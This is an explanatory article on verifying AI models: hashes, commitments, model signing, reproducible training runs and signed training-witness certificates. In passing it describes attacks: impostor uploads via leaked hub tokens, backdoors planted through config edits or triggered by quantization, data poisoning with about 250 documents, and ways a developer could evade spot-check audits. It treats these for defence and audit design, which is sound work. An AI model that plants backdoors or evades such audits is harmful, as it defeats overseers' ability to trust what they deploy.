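# Reproducibility of AI Systems: Published Hashes, Provenance Records and What Closed Labs Disclose

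## What a hash can and cannot show about an AI system

Most people use AI models through a website or an app, where they see a name, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and replies. The model, its training data and the programs used to make it are on the company's servers, so nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from the company. Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers have proposed ways to check the company's account. Many of the proposals start from a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. Others add signed records of how a developer trained a model, or hardware that reports which program it is running. Most of these tools come from ordinary computer security, and they suit some questions about AI much better than others.

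An AI model is stored as a set of large files containing numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its job well. The *training code* is the program that makes the adjustments, and the *training data* is the text, images or other material that the program works through. A chatbot user deals with the *deployed system*, which is everything that shapes a reply. It includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts in front of every conversation), filters that block some requests, routing software that picks which of several models gets a question, and the serving code with its settings. An operator can change the system prompt overnight, and users may then complain that "the model" has changed even though the weight files are bit-for-bit identical.

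So people who ask whether an AI system is what its developer claims may have quite different things in mind. Four questions cover most of it:

1. **Is this the same file?** A hospital downloads a model and wants to know that nobody altered it on the way.
2. **What was it made from?** A novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her books.
3. **Is it what is running?** A customer pays for a large model and suspects that the provider is serving a cheaper one.
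4. **Is the description of it true?** A regulator reads that a developer removed private medical records from its training data, and wants to know whether it really did.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 256 bits (32 bytes), whether the input is one word or a terabyte of weights. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string. If a single bit of the file changes, the string is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer who offers weights for download can therefore publish their hash, and anyone who downloads them can hash their copy and compare.

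A published hash lets someone who holds a model's weight file check that it matches the file originally hashed. Someone who can only send questions to a service has no file to check. The hash doesn't reveal the training data or show which weights a server has loaded. It also doesn't show that the file contains a working model, because even a file of random numbers has a valid hash.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that has a field for "model authenticity". Developers who distribute files can enter a secure hash there, and those who run a service can enter the web address that receives users' requests. An address is much weaker evidence of which model is in use than a hash, because the operator can change the weights behind it at any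 time.

A hash of a secret file can still commit its author to the file's contents. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that their new model had found serious flaws in widely used software. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead printed hashes of some of the reports and of working attacks. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of telling the affected party. Readers can then hash the document and check that it is the one the researchers had in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, the hashes prove nothing about what the files contain.

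A published value that ties its author to specific data in this way, without revealing the data, is called a *commitment*. Cryptographers require a commitment to be *hiding*, so that nobody can learn the data from the published value, and *binding*, so that the author cannot later produce different data that matches the same value (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026).

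A plain hash commits a developer to the data that was hashed, but it may not keep that data secret. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a single line that reads either "trained on customer emails: yes" or "trained on customer emails: no". Anyone can hash both versions and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing and keeping that number secret until the data is revealed. Anyone trying to guess the data would then have to guess the random number too, which is infeasible.

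A secret random number matters more when the hashed data is easier to guess. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into the hashes of its later vulnerability reports, and the list does not include a random number. That is probably fine, because a guesser would have to reproduce pages of technical detail exactly. Nobody will guess billions of model weights either, but if a company's secret model is an exact copy of one that anybody can download, outsiders could discover this by hashing the public files and comparing the result with the company's plain hash. A proper commitment would prevent this.

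In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) include a random number when they commit to a model's weights. They first round each weight to eight decimal places so that tiny differences in computer arithmetic do not change the hash. Their commitment therefore covers the rounded weights, and two models that differ only beyond the eighth decimal place can share it.

### Who published it, and when

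A hash alone does not show who produced it, but a *signature* can link a file to the holder of a secret key. The holder uses the key to compute a mark from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the mark. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system maintained by volunteers, signs its announcements this way. Its *bits from the release team* (2026) ends in a block of seemingly random characters, which readers can use to check that the holder of a particular key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show whether the message is true.

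Signatures may also become insecure sooner than hashes. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the newer US "post-quantum" standards are unaffected and urged everyone to adopt them. Those standards replace older methods of signing and agreeing on keys, but not ordinary hash functions. This suggests, but does not prove, that the signatures on old records are at greater risk than the hashes. An archive that must last for decades would do well to re-sign its records under the new standards.

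A commitment is useful in a dispute only if both sides accept when it appeared. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of hashes for its vulnerability findings, with 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026, and promises never to remove one. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, and the company notes that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who saved no copy of the page has to trust Anthropic's dates.

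A *transparency log* is meant to make that trust unnecessary. It is a public record that people can add to, but nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. A common way to build one is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new entry. Changing an old entry then changes every hash after it, and anyone who kept a later hash will see the mismatch. Xu and colleagues chain the records of a training run this way, and each entry lists the documents used in a step, some test scores and a commitment to the weights at that point. They suggest putting the final values, with a timestamp, on a blockchain, a public log that many independent computers maintain together (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). An older and cheaper method is to print the latest hash in a newspaper.

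### A billion documents under one hash

A single hash of the entire training set is not enough to answer the novelist's question, because nobody could check anything against it without receiving the entire set. A *Merkle tree* avoids this problem. The developer hashes every document separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. The root is 32 bytes long and commits the developer to every document in the set.

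Take eight documents with hashes H1 to H8, and suppose the developer has published the root. To show that document 3 is in the set, the developer hands over just three hashes: H4, H12 (the hash of the first pair) and H5678 (the hash that covers the whole other half). The checker hashes document 3 to get H3 and then computes:

- H34 from H3 and H4
- H1234 from H12 and H34
- the root from H1234 and H5678

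If the result equals the published root, document 3 was in the committed set. A proof for a set of eight documents takes three hashes because 2³ = 8, and each doubling of the set adds one more. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a proof for a set of a billion documents takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The checker sees none of the other documents.

A published hash can help prove that a document belongs to a list the developer committed to, but not that the developer trained the model on that list, or only on that list. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own ledger, where an auditor can check that the records are intact but not that the training happened as recorded. They also compute the ledger's root from document IDs, so unless each ID depends on the document's text, somebody could change the text without changing the root.

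A plain Merkle tree can provide a short proof that a book is in the set, but not that it is absent. For a short proof of absence, the developer would have to keep the entries in sorted order, so that it could show that the two entries on either side of the book's place are adjacent.

### Rebuilding software, and rebuilding models

People can verify more reliably what ordinary software was made from. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into the program that computers run. If the source is public, anyone can compile it again and compare the results. But two compilations often differ in trivial ways, for example because the compiler wrote the current time into the file. The Reproducible Builds project works on removing such differences. Its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions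 can recreate the result bit for bit, which anyone can check by comparing two hashes. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* points out that when several strangers rebuild a program and get the same hash, they can treat a copy with a different hash as suspect.

At least one large project now requires packages to be reproducible. In May 2026 Debian's release team began blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible. In a follow-up, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), the team allowed for exceptions, which it hopes will become fewer.

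A model is much harder to rebuild, because an outsider would need the training data and code, which most developers keep private, and computing power on the scale of the original run. Even with the same data and code, two runs usually produce slightly different weights, and therefore different hashes, because chips working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

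### What is running on someone else's computer

Rebuilding also does not help a customer who never receives a file. Allen and colleagues say that organizations quite often claim to run one program but run, or are suspected of running, another. Two tools address this problem.

With special hardware, a published hash can help a person who doesn't have the file, because the chip does the hashing. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot read with ordinary software. Through *remote attestation*, the chip sends a signed report of the software loaded there, typically as a hash. Someone with an embarrassing medical question could have their phone check that report against a published hash before sending the question. They would still need some reason to think that the software with that hash is harmless, such as public source code and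 a reproducible build.

The method is fast enough for everyday use. Allen and colleagues report that on Nvidia's chips it slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7%, and larger models hardly at all. Its weak point is that users must trust the hardware. The designers of these chips aimed to stop software attacks, and a person with physical access to the machine has more ways to attack it. A manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid reports for a fake environment. A mistake in the built-in code of some processors, known as ÆPIC Leak, let attackers forge reports with software alone.

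The other tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that somebody did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that uses a private model to approve or deny claims. An auditor has tested the model, and a customer wants to verify that the same model is handling her claim. The company publishes a commitment to the model during the audit. With each decision, it sends a proof that the committed model produced that decision from the customer's data. She can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting any chip.

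Such proofs are rare because they take so much computation. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a proof took about a minute on a powerful server for a network with only about 18 million weights. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights. Even with a proof, if the company has committed only to its weights, it can still change the filter that decides which claims reach the model.

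Cryptography helps least with the fourth question. Allen and colleagues give the example of a trusted computer that can prove a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. A developer can likewise hash, sign and log the statement that it removed all medical records from its training data, and every check will pass whether or not the statement is true. Some claims, such as a model's accuracy on a given test, can be expressed as computations and proved cryptographically. But Luck and colleagues show that a developer who knows the test in advance can build a model that passes it and behaves quite differently afterwards. Answering the fourth question usually requires a person with access, such as an auditor or a judge. An earlier commitment helps that person because it prevents the developer from swapping the evidence undetected.

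### Three degrees of openness

How far an outsider gets with any of this depends on what the developer has released.

| What outsiders can see | Fully open model | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training code | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Training data | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Deployed system | Yes, on their own computers | Yes, on their own computers | Replies, and whatever the developer discloses |

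With a *fully open* model, a researcher can check the files, search the training data for a particular book and, given enough money, try to train the model again. With an *open-weight* model, such as those in Meta's Llama family, a researcher can hash the files but must mostly take the developer's word for where they came from. People who run either kind on their own machines know what is running, but those who use it through someone else's service have to trust the operator.

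Users of a closed model do not have its weights, so they currently have nothing to compare with a published hash. The hash does commit the developer to a specific file, and a court or auditor that later obtains the weights can check whether they match. Carlini and colleagues set a deadline for opening their commitments, because a software flaw is no longer dangerous to discuss once people have patched it. Commercial model weights have no such date, since a developer may want to keep them secret for as long as they have any value. Until someone can compel the developer to open the commitment, outsiders cannot tell a hash of the real model from a hash of a file of random numbers.

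## Open models: signed weights and repeatable training

People who download a model can hash the files and compare the result with a published value, but they need to get that value from a safe source. Many people download from model hubs, which are websites for sharing models, and an attacker who can replace the weights on a hub can probably also replace a hash printed beside them.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how easily an attacker could pass off a model as someone else's. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular hub, which a thief could have used to upload files from other people's accounts. Some attackers instead upload a harmful model under a name that looks like a well-known company's. Hugging Face lets publishers sign what they upload, but fewer than 2% of the models there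 are signed. One likely reason is that publishers have to create a secret key, protect it for years and tell everyone which public key goes with it.

### How model signing works

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced the first stable version of a free tool for signing models. The team, from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, built the tool through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format as a standard that other tools can use.

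Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

1. The publisher's computer hashes every file that belongs to the model.
2. It writes the hashes into a list called a *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers all the files.
4. It records the signature in a public transparency log. (Publishers who use their own keys can skip this.)
5. The user's computer hashes the downloaded files, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

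The manifest covers the weights, the model's settings and its *tokenizer*, which splits text into the pieces, or *tokens*, that the model works with. An attacker could leave the weights alone and tamper with the smaller files. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention backdoors that an attacker can add just by editing the file that describes the network's structure.

Hashing takes most of the time needed to sign a model. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues on a powerful server, hashing and signing Llama 3.1 8B, about 30 gigabytes of files, took 1.5 seconds. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. The signature added about half a second in each case. To save time, the tool can split large files into one-gigabyte chunks, hash each one separately and then hash the list of results. The result differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the person checking it has to split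 the file the same way.

Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, lets publishers sign without having to keep a secret key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft, and the tool creates a new key pair. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that account. The tool signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's log, after which the secret key is no longer needed. The log returns a Merkle proof that it contains the entry. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this proof lets users check the signature even after the certificate has expired.

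An attacker who gets into a publisher's account can sign a harmful model, but the signature goes into a public log. The publisher will notice the unauthorized signature if it monitors the log, but otherwise it may never find out.

The user also has to tell the tool whose signature to expect, because an impostor can produce a valid signature with their own account. That signature will fool anyone who doesn't know which account the company uses.

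### Who signs, and what a signature leaves out

Since March 2025, a month before the tool's official launch, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its online catalog. Each signed model has a "Signed" badge, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives the commands for checking one. NVIDIA signs with its own key, and users download the matching certificate from its website. The announcement's screenshot shows Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA that it came from Meta.

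Other organizations have been more tentative. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's hub, signed models automatically when people uploaded them. Automatic signing would help with the low uptake seen on Hugging Face, since publishers would not have to do anything extra. But users would have to trust the hub to sign only what the account's owner uploaded. The software company Red Hat offers a version of the signing tool as a "Tech Preview", according to its *Model Transparency*.

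Signing lets users check whether they have the same file, which is the first of the four questions, and who published it. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that a signature doesn't show how the publisher made the model or what the model does. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as training data sources and hardware to the signed record, but the publisher would still supply them. Users also need the files to check the signature, so people who use open weights through a hosting company can't do so, and some hosts serve the weights badly.

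A proposal from March 2026 would extend signatures all the way from the training data to each reply. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, describes a chain of signed records, each containing a hash of the one before:

- The training record contains the Merkle root of all the training documents.
- The weights record contains a hash of the weights.
- If someone quantizes the model, another record gives the hashes before and after, and how far each layer changed.
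- The deployment record ties a signing key to the weights on a particular server, along with a report from the server's hardware.
- The server uses that key to sign every reply, together with a hash of the user's request.

Someone who receives a suspicious reply could then follow the chain back to the list of training documents. The chain includes a quantization record because attackers can make a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it. A layer that changed far more than the others could be a sign of tampering.

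The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not itself a standard. Sharif, its only author, submitted it as an individual draft, without the backing of an IETF working group. Such drafts are valid for at most six months, and this version expired on October 2, 2026. Its signatures use ECDSA P-256, which is also Sigstore's default. A large enough quantum computer could break this method, an important problem that Sharif leaves for later.

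The link between the first two records is a bigger problem because nothing in the chain shows that the developer trained the model on the listed documents. The ledger of Xu and colleagues has the same gap. Sharif's sample training record includes the field "all_licensed: true", which is the developer's own unverified claim.

### Models released with their data

An outsider could test that link by retraining the model from the listed documents and comparing the weights, but only if the model is fully open. Researchers have also worked on ways to prove training without repeating it.

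An early example is Pythia, a set of models of several sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained with the same recipe and released in 2023. EleutherAI also published *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved partway through training. Researchers used them to study how models memorize text and pick up new abilities. The models are weak by today's standards, and the largest does no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

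The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has since become one of the main developers of fully open models. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), it released its first OLMo models in February 2024, OLMo 2 that November and Olmo 3 in November 2025. Its newest suite, Olmicro, came out on November 30, 2026, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a modern successor to Pythia. It has five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. These are base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to chat. Ai2 released:

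- the final weights and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them saved 1,000 training steps apart
- the training data, which ranges from hundreds of billions of tokens for the smallest model to more than five trillion for the largest
- the training code, the logs and the test results

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, takes about a day for the smallest model on one machine with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. Many university departments could afford to repeat that. The largest model takes about a week on 16 such machines. The largest Olmo 3 models are bigger still, with 32 billion weights. Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports that one late stage of training for an updated version, Olmo 3.1 Think, ran for an extra 21 days on 224 chips. Repeating just those 21 days would take more than 100,000 chip-hours.

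Ai2 counts Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open too. The latest version of Apertus comes with the full training code, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) points to a public list of every dataset with its exact version and license. The versions matter because people add and delete data after publication, and someone who trains on a later copy will not get the same model.

A model cannot be fully open if the model it builds on is not. Ai2's research agent DR Tulu comes with the data and code for its own training, but its developers started from an open-weight model whose original training data is not fully available. *Project Greenhouse* therefore does not count DR Tulu as fully open.

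Published checkpoints also let outsiders catch mistakes in a developer's account of training. For the middle stage of training OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 tried several orderings of the data and called each attempt an "ingredient". According to Ai2's description of the release, the final model came from the third ingredient. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the hashes of the released model with those of the third ingredient's last checkpoint and found that they did not match. The hashes can't show whether somebody uploaded the wrong file, made another change or described the process incorrectly. If the model had been closed, nobody outside the company could have found the mismatch.

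Files on a hub can also change after a study is finished, so some researchers record exactly what they used. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the hash of the snapshot used for every open model, including 25 versions of OLMo.

### Training the same model twice

Outsiders have repeated some of Ai2's training on a small scale. DataDecide is a collection of small models that Ai2 released for comparing training datasets. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers tried to rebuild the pretraining of some of these models. The checkpoints came without the training settings, so the researchers recovered the settings from Ai2's scripts.

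Training starts from random weights, which a program generates from a number called the *seed*. The researchers checked released runs of models with 150 million or 1 billion weights, and for each run they found one seed that reproduced the starting weights exactly. Other seeds matched only in a few places where every weight is 1 whatever the seed. This is good evidence about how the runs began. But when the researchers repeated a later stage of training with the same starting model and seed, the two results were not identical bit for bit.

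*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone with enough computing power could follow the published recipe for a larger model, such as OLMo, Apertus, Marin or Pythia, and get a similar model but not the same weights. A hash comparison would then fail even if the developer had been honest.

### Why the results drift apart

One cause is rounding, which depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

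- From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again.
- If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008. Then 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Real chips keep more digits for long sums, but they compute an enormous number of these sums. A graphics chip (GPU) splits each sum into thousands of parts and adds them in parallel, in an order that can depend on which part finishes first. Every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny rounding difference early on can grow.

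Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, identified several other causes when they built Open-1B, a model meant to come out the same on any common chip:

| Cause | Why runs differ | What Gensyn did |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Different chips combine the parts of a sum in different orders | Fixed one order for all chips |
| Multiplying and adding | Some programs round once at the end, others after each operation | Always round after each |
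| Numbers very close to zero | Apple's GPUs treat them as zero, while others keep them | Always treat them as zero |
| Random numbers | Different chips turn the same seed into different sequences | Compute each number from the seed and its position |
| Order of documents | It changes with the number of chips | Fixed one order for any number of chips |

The drift is small but not negligible. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of models with extremely simple weights, reports differences of up to about 0.02 *nats*, a unit of prediction error, between repeats with the same seed. A gap of 0.02 nats means that one model gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on average. For comparison, Open-1B's error fell by 0.02 nats over the last quarter of its training. In unstable setups, the drift could determine whether training stalled.

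Those repeats shared a seed. Different seeds also change the starting weights and the order of the data, so they would presumably spread the results at least as widely. Researchers often train several copies to account for this. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) records the versions of all 129 software packages and a SHA-256 hash of the data, but does not claim that a run would repeat exactly. It trains each version of its model with three seeds and looks for consistent effects.

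Training can be repeated exactly, though. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers recorded the random choices made in training and replayed them, reproducing seven deep-learning models exactly. Common training software also has a "deterministic" mode, which gives the same result each time on the same kind of machine. According to *DASH* (2026), using this mode in FlashAttention-3, a program that handles a demanding part of training, can reduce its speed by up to 37.9%. *DASH* also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. If that is right, some closed labs may be able to repeat their own runs exactly, although outsiders can't check.

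### A training run that anyone can replay

A deterministic mode doesn't help an auditor whose chips differ from the developer's, so Gensyn made the training of Open-1B repeatable across different types of chips. Gensyn trained the model, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. It published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can load a checkpoint, process the same documents in the same order, and check whether the resulting hash matches the published one. This works on NVIDIA's GPUs, Apple's chips and ordinary processors.

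Gensyn's throughput figures imply that a single H100, the NVIDIA chip it used, would take about 15 minutes to compute a typical step and more than two years to complete the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different steps. Each time technical problems forced them to restart the run, they tried out this check themselves by repeating some steps and comparing the new hashes with the old ones.

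They also write that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that they trained the model as declared. That is too strong, because a developer can publish any hash it likes. The proof comes from replaying the steps, and replaying only some of them leaves gaps. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model of any size. A typical Open-1B step covers roughly 3,500 documents of average length, so a dishonest developer could fit all 250 into one step. Auditors who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of catching it. (Whether poison from a single step would survive the rest of training is less clear.)

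The auditors also depend on RepOps, Gensyn's library for doing the arithmetic identically on every chip. Gensyn describes the library as proprietary.

The method also made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software, and the run took 48 H100s almost 28 days. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 used to pretrain OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of tests where OLMo 2 1B scored 31.9. A company competing to build the best model would be unlikely to accept such a slowdown in its main training run.

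### Does open source AI have to include the data?

All of this assumes that the developer can publish the training data. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, decided not to require developers to publish the data for open-source AI. Its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 requires the weights and the complete code for training and running the model. Hatta explains that it requires only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system from the same or similar data.

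The main reason is legal. While the definition was still a draft, a supporter on the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out that EU law allows developers to copy many publicly available texts for AI training, but not to republish them. A developer could therefore train a model legally but break the law by releasing the dataset. Using only works whose copyright has expired doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rules differ between countries. For example, the first version of Mickey Mouse is free to use in the United States but still under copyright in Germany.

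Critics say the definition requires too little. Open-source software has to come in the form programmers would want for changing it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends software users' rights, argues that a description of the data doesn't meet that standard, because nobody can use a similar dataset to reproduce how the developers built the system. Some members of the Debian community say most models that meet the definition would fail Debian's own rules for free software.

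Part of the disagreement is about what people want to do with a model. One participant in the forum discussion wrote that retraining a model with 7 billion weights was far beyond their budget, so they needed the weights to make changes. Another objected that developers had trained models on code he had released under a license with conditions, and that granting a simple right to use those models ignored his rights.

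Soofi S is a German and English model whose developers trained it mostly on public data, but also on a commercially licensed collection that they can't share. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) states that the model meets the Open Source Initiative's definition but would fail stricter European proposals, under which anyone must be able to redistribute every token of the training data. A novelist could search most of the data for her books, but she would have to rely on the developers' description of the licensed part.

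The critics have the stronger case when it comes to checking how a developer made a model, because nobody can repeat a training run without the data. But Hatta notes that even the strictest level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which covers 17 components including the raw data, checkpoints and logs, does not guarantee that someone who rebuilds a model will get the same weights.

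## Training Witnesses: proving which data a model was trained on

Auditors can replay parts of Open-1B's training because Gensyn published the data. Most developers won't publish theirs, but they may still want to convince others of facts about it, often that it didn't include the questions from a particular test. If it did, the model may have memorized the answers, and a high score means little. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) proposes a signed record of the whole training run that outsiders could search for particular texts without receiving the data.

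### Logging a run and replaying parts of it

The basic idea dates from 2021, when Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, were looking for a way to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights, but only the real owner should have a log of how training produced them. The owner saves checkpoints and notes which data went into each step. A judge can then load a checkpoint, repeat the steps that follow it and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. (Because of rounding, it usually won't match exactly.)

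Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights to a convincing fake log would take at least as much computation as training. But according to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers showed that someone can forge a log that passes the check with less computation than honest training takes.

A developer that wants to hide some of its data is harder to catch than someone who has stolen a model, because the developer has plenty of computing power and the real training log. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this case with a method called proof-of-training-data, in which the developer gives a trusted auditor all the data, the code and the checkpoints.

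The developer also has to compute its random seed from the hashes of all the documents, plus a number it chooses. Changing one bit of one document completely changes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't train on one dataset and later find another that would explain the same weights.

The auditor also tests what the model has memorized. A model predicts documents unusually well just after training on them, and the effect fades as training continues. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the documents that supposedly came just before it, the developer probably skipped them or faked the checkpoint. Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, and detected several kinds of fake by testing only 1% of the documents. They estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

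The memory test can't reveal documents that the auditor doesn't know about. Repeating the right part of the training would expose them, but a developer that adds a modest amount of data in a few places would probably not be caught. For this reason, Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

### What goes into the record

Liu and Sharma want to detect added data too, without the auditor having to repeat any training. Their software runs on the developer's computers, alongside the training code.

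Each training step starts with the current weights, a *batch* of data and the state of the *optimizer*, which is the part of the training code that decides how far to move each weight. The optimizer's state usually includes running averages of earlier changes. The step produces new weights and a new optimizer state. For every step, the software does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the step.
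2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state after the step.
3. It computes a random-looking number from the record so far, which decides whether to replay the step. In the tests, this happened for 1% of steps.
4. If it replays the step, it runs the training program that the developer committed to at the start and compares the results with those of the actual run.
5. It signs the record, together with a hash of the previous one.

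The developer must commit to the result of each step before anyone knows whether the software will replay that step, so the developer can't cheat only on steps that won't be checked. The fingerprints at the end of each step must match those at the start of the next, which stops the developer from inserting an unrecorded step. Each signing key is used for only one step, and the software hashes it to derive the next key, so someone who steals a key can't use it to rewrite earlier records.

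The finished chain of records is a certificate that people can check without a GPU by reading it once from start to finish. Liu and Sharma ran this check on a single server CPU core, and memory use did not grow with the certificate's length.

For the data, the software keeps an ordinary secure hash of each batch and a quick hash of every run of *L* tokens, with *L* fixed in advance. If *L* is 50, there is a hash for tokens 1 to 50, another for tokens 2 to 51, and so on. Someone who wonders whether a test question or a passage from her novel was in the training data can hash its tokens the same way and search the certificate. Liu and Sharma also built a public website that checks certificates and compares their hashes with those of known datasets.

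A developer that publishes the quick hashes in order, along with the formula people need for searching, might let others recover its training data. Neighboring hashes cover almost the same tokens, so anyone who knows the formula can combine two of them into a number that depends only on the token that left the window and the one that entered it. The large test models had a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens, so a computer could quickly find the pair that fits.

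### How the fingerprint catches small changes

Storing all the weights at every step would take too much time and space, so the software first reduces them to far fewer numbers. For each row, it multiplies the weights by random factors and adds up the results, then repeats this several times with different factors. This is called a *projection*. The software then hashes the sums.

Suppose a row has three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the only sum is *a* + 2*b* + 3*c*. Changing one weight always changes the sum, so a cheat has to change at least two to keep it the same, for example by raising *a* by 2 and lowering *b* by 1. With a second sum that uses different random factors, the cheat has to change all three. In general, if each row has *l* sums, a hidden change must affect at least *l* + 1 weights in that row.

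If a developer alters a few weights between two steps, or after the last one, the fingerprints no longer match and the certificate fails. If the developer alters them during a step, the fingerprint records the altered weights, and only a replay can show that the step should have produced different ones. A replay also compares one randomly chosen weight with its correct value, which may catch a change that the projection misses. The chance of catching it grows with the number of weights affected.

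### How likely a cheat is to escape

In a simplified example, the software replays each step with a probability of 1%, and a replay always exposes a false step. A single false step then has a 99% chance of going undetected. The chance that every false step goes undetected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if there are 300 of them, and about 0.004% if there are 1,000.

A developer could keep trying until it passed by chance, which would take about 20 attempts on average with 300 false steps. Liu and Sharma's proof therefore assumes that the verifier registers every attempt under a one-time number and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

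Their actual guarantee is weaker than the example, because a replay doesn't always expose a false step. It will expose a wrong optimizer state, which the software compares in full, and any change that shows up in the projection. But if a cheat alters the weights without affecting either, only the comparison of one random weight can catch it. Leaving aside the tiny chance that someone breaks the cryptography, such a step escapes with a probability of at most

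1 − *p* × *g* / *n*

where *p* is the chance of a replay, *n* is the number of weights in the model and *g* is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change can affect. For *k* false steps, the guarantee is this number to the power of *k*.

For large models, the formula gives only a weak guarantee. If a model has a billion weights and a hidden change must affect at least 100 of them, the guaranteed chance of catching a false step is 0.01 × 100 / 1,000,000,000, or one in a billion. Even a hidden change to half the weights would have a 22% chance of going undetected over 300 steps.

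The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, although real chips round their results. The case for the method therefore depends heavily on experiments, particularly on whether someone cheating could benefit from a change that the projection misses.

### The tests

Liu and Sharma tried to alter the behavior of a trained model with 100 million weights on a chosen set of texts, while leaving its projection and its behavior on other texts unchanged. Every altered model they plotted failed the fingerprint check, because rounding left small traces. Models that changed a lot on the chosen texts also tended to change on the others. These results are encouraging, but the attack was on a finished model, so they don't show what someone could achieve with tiny changes spread over thousands of training steps.

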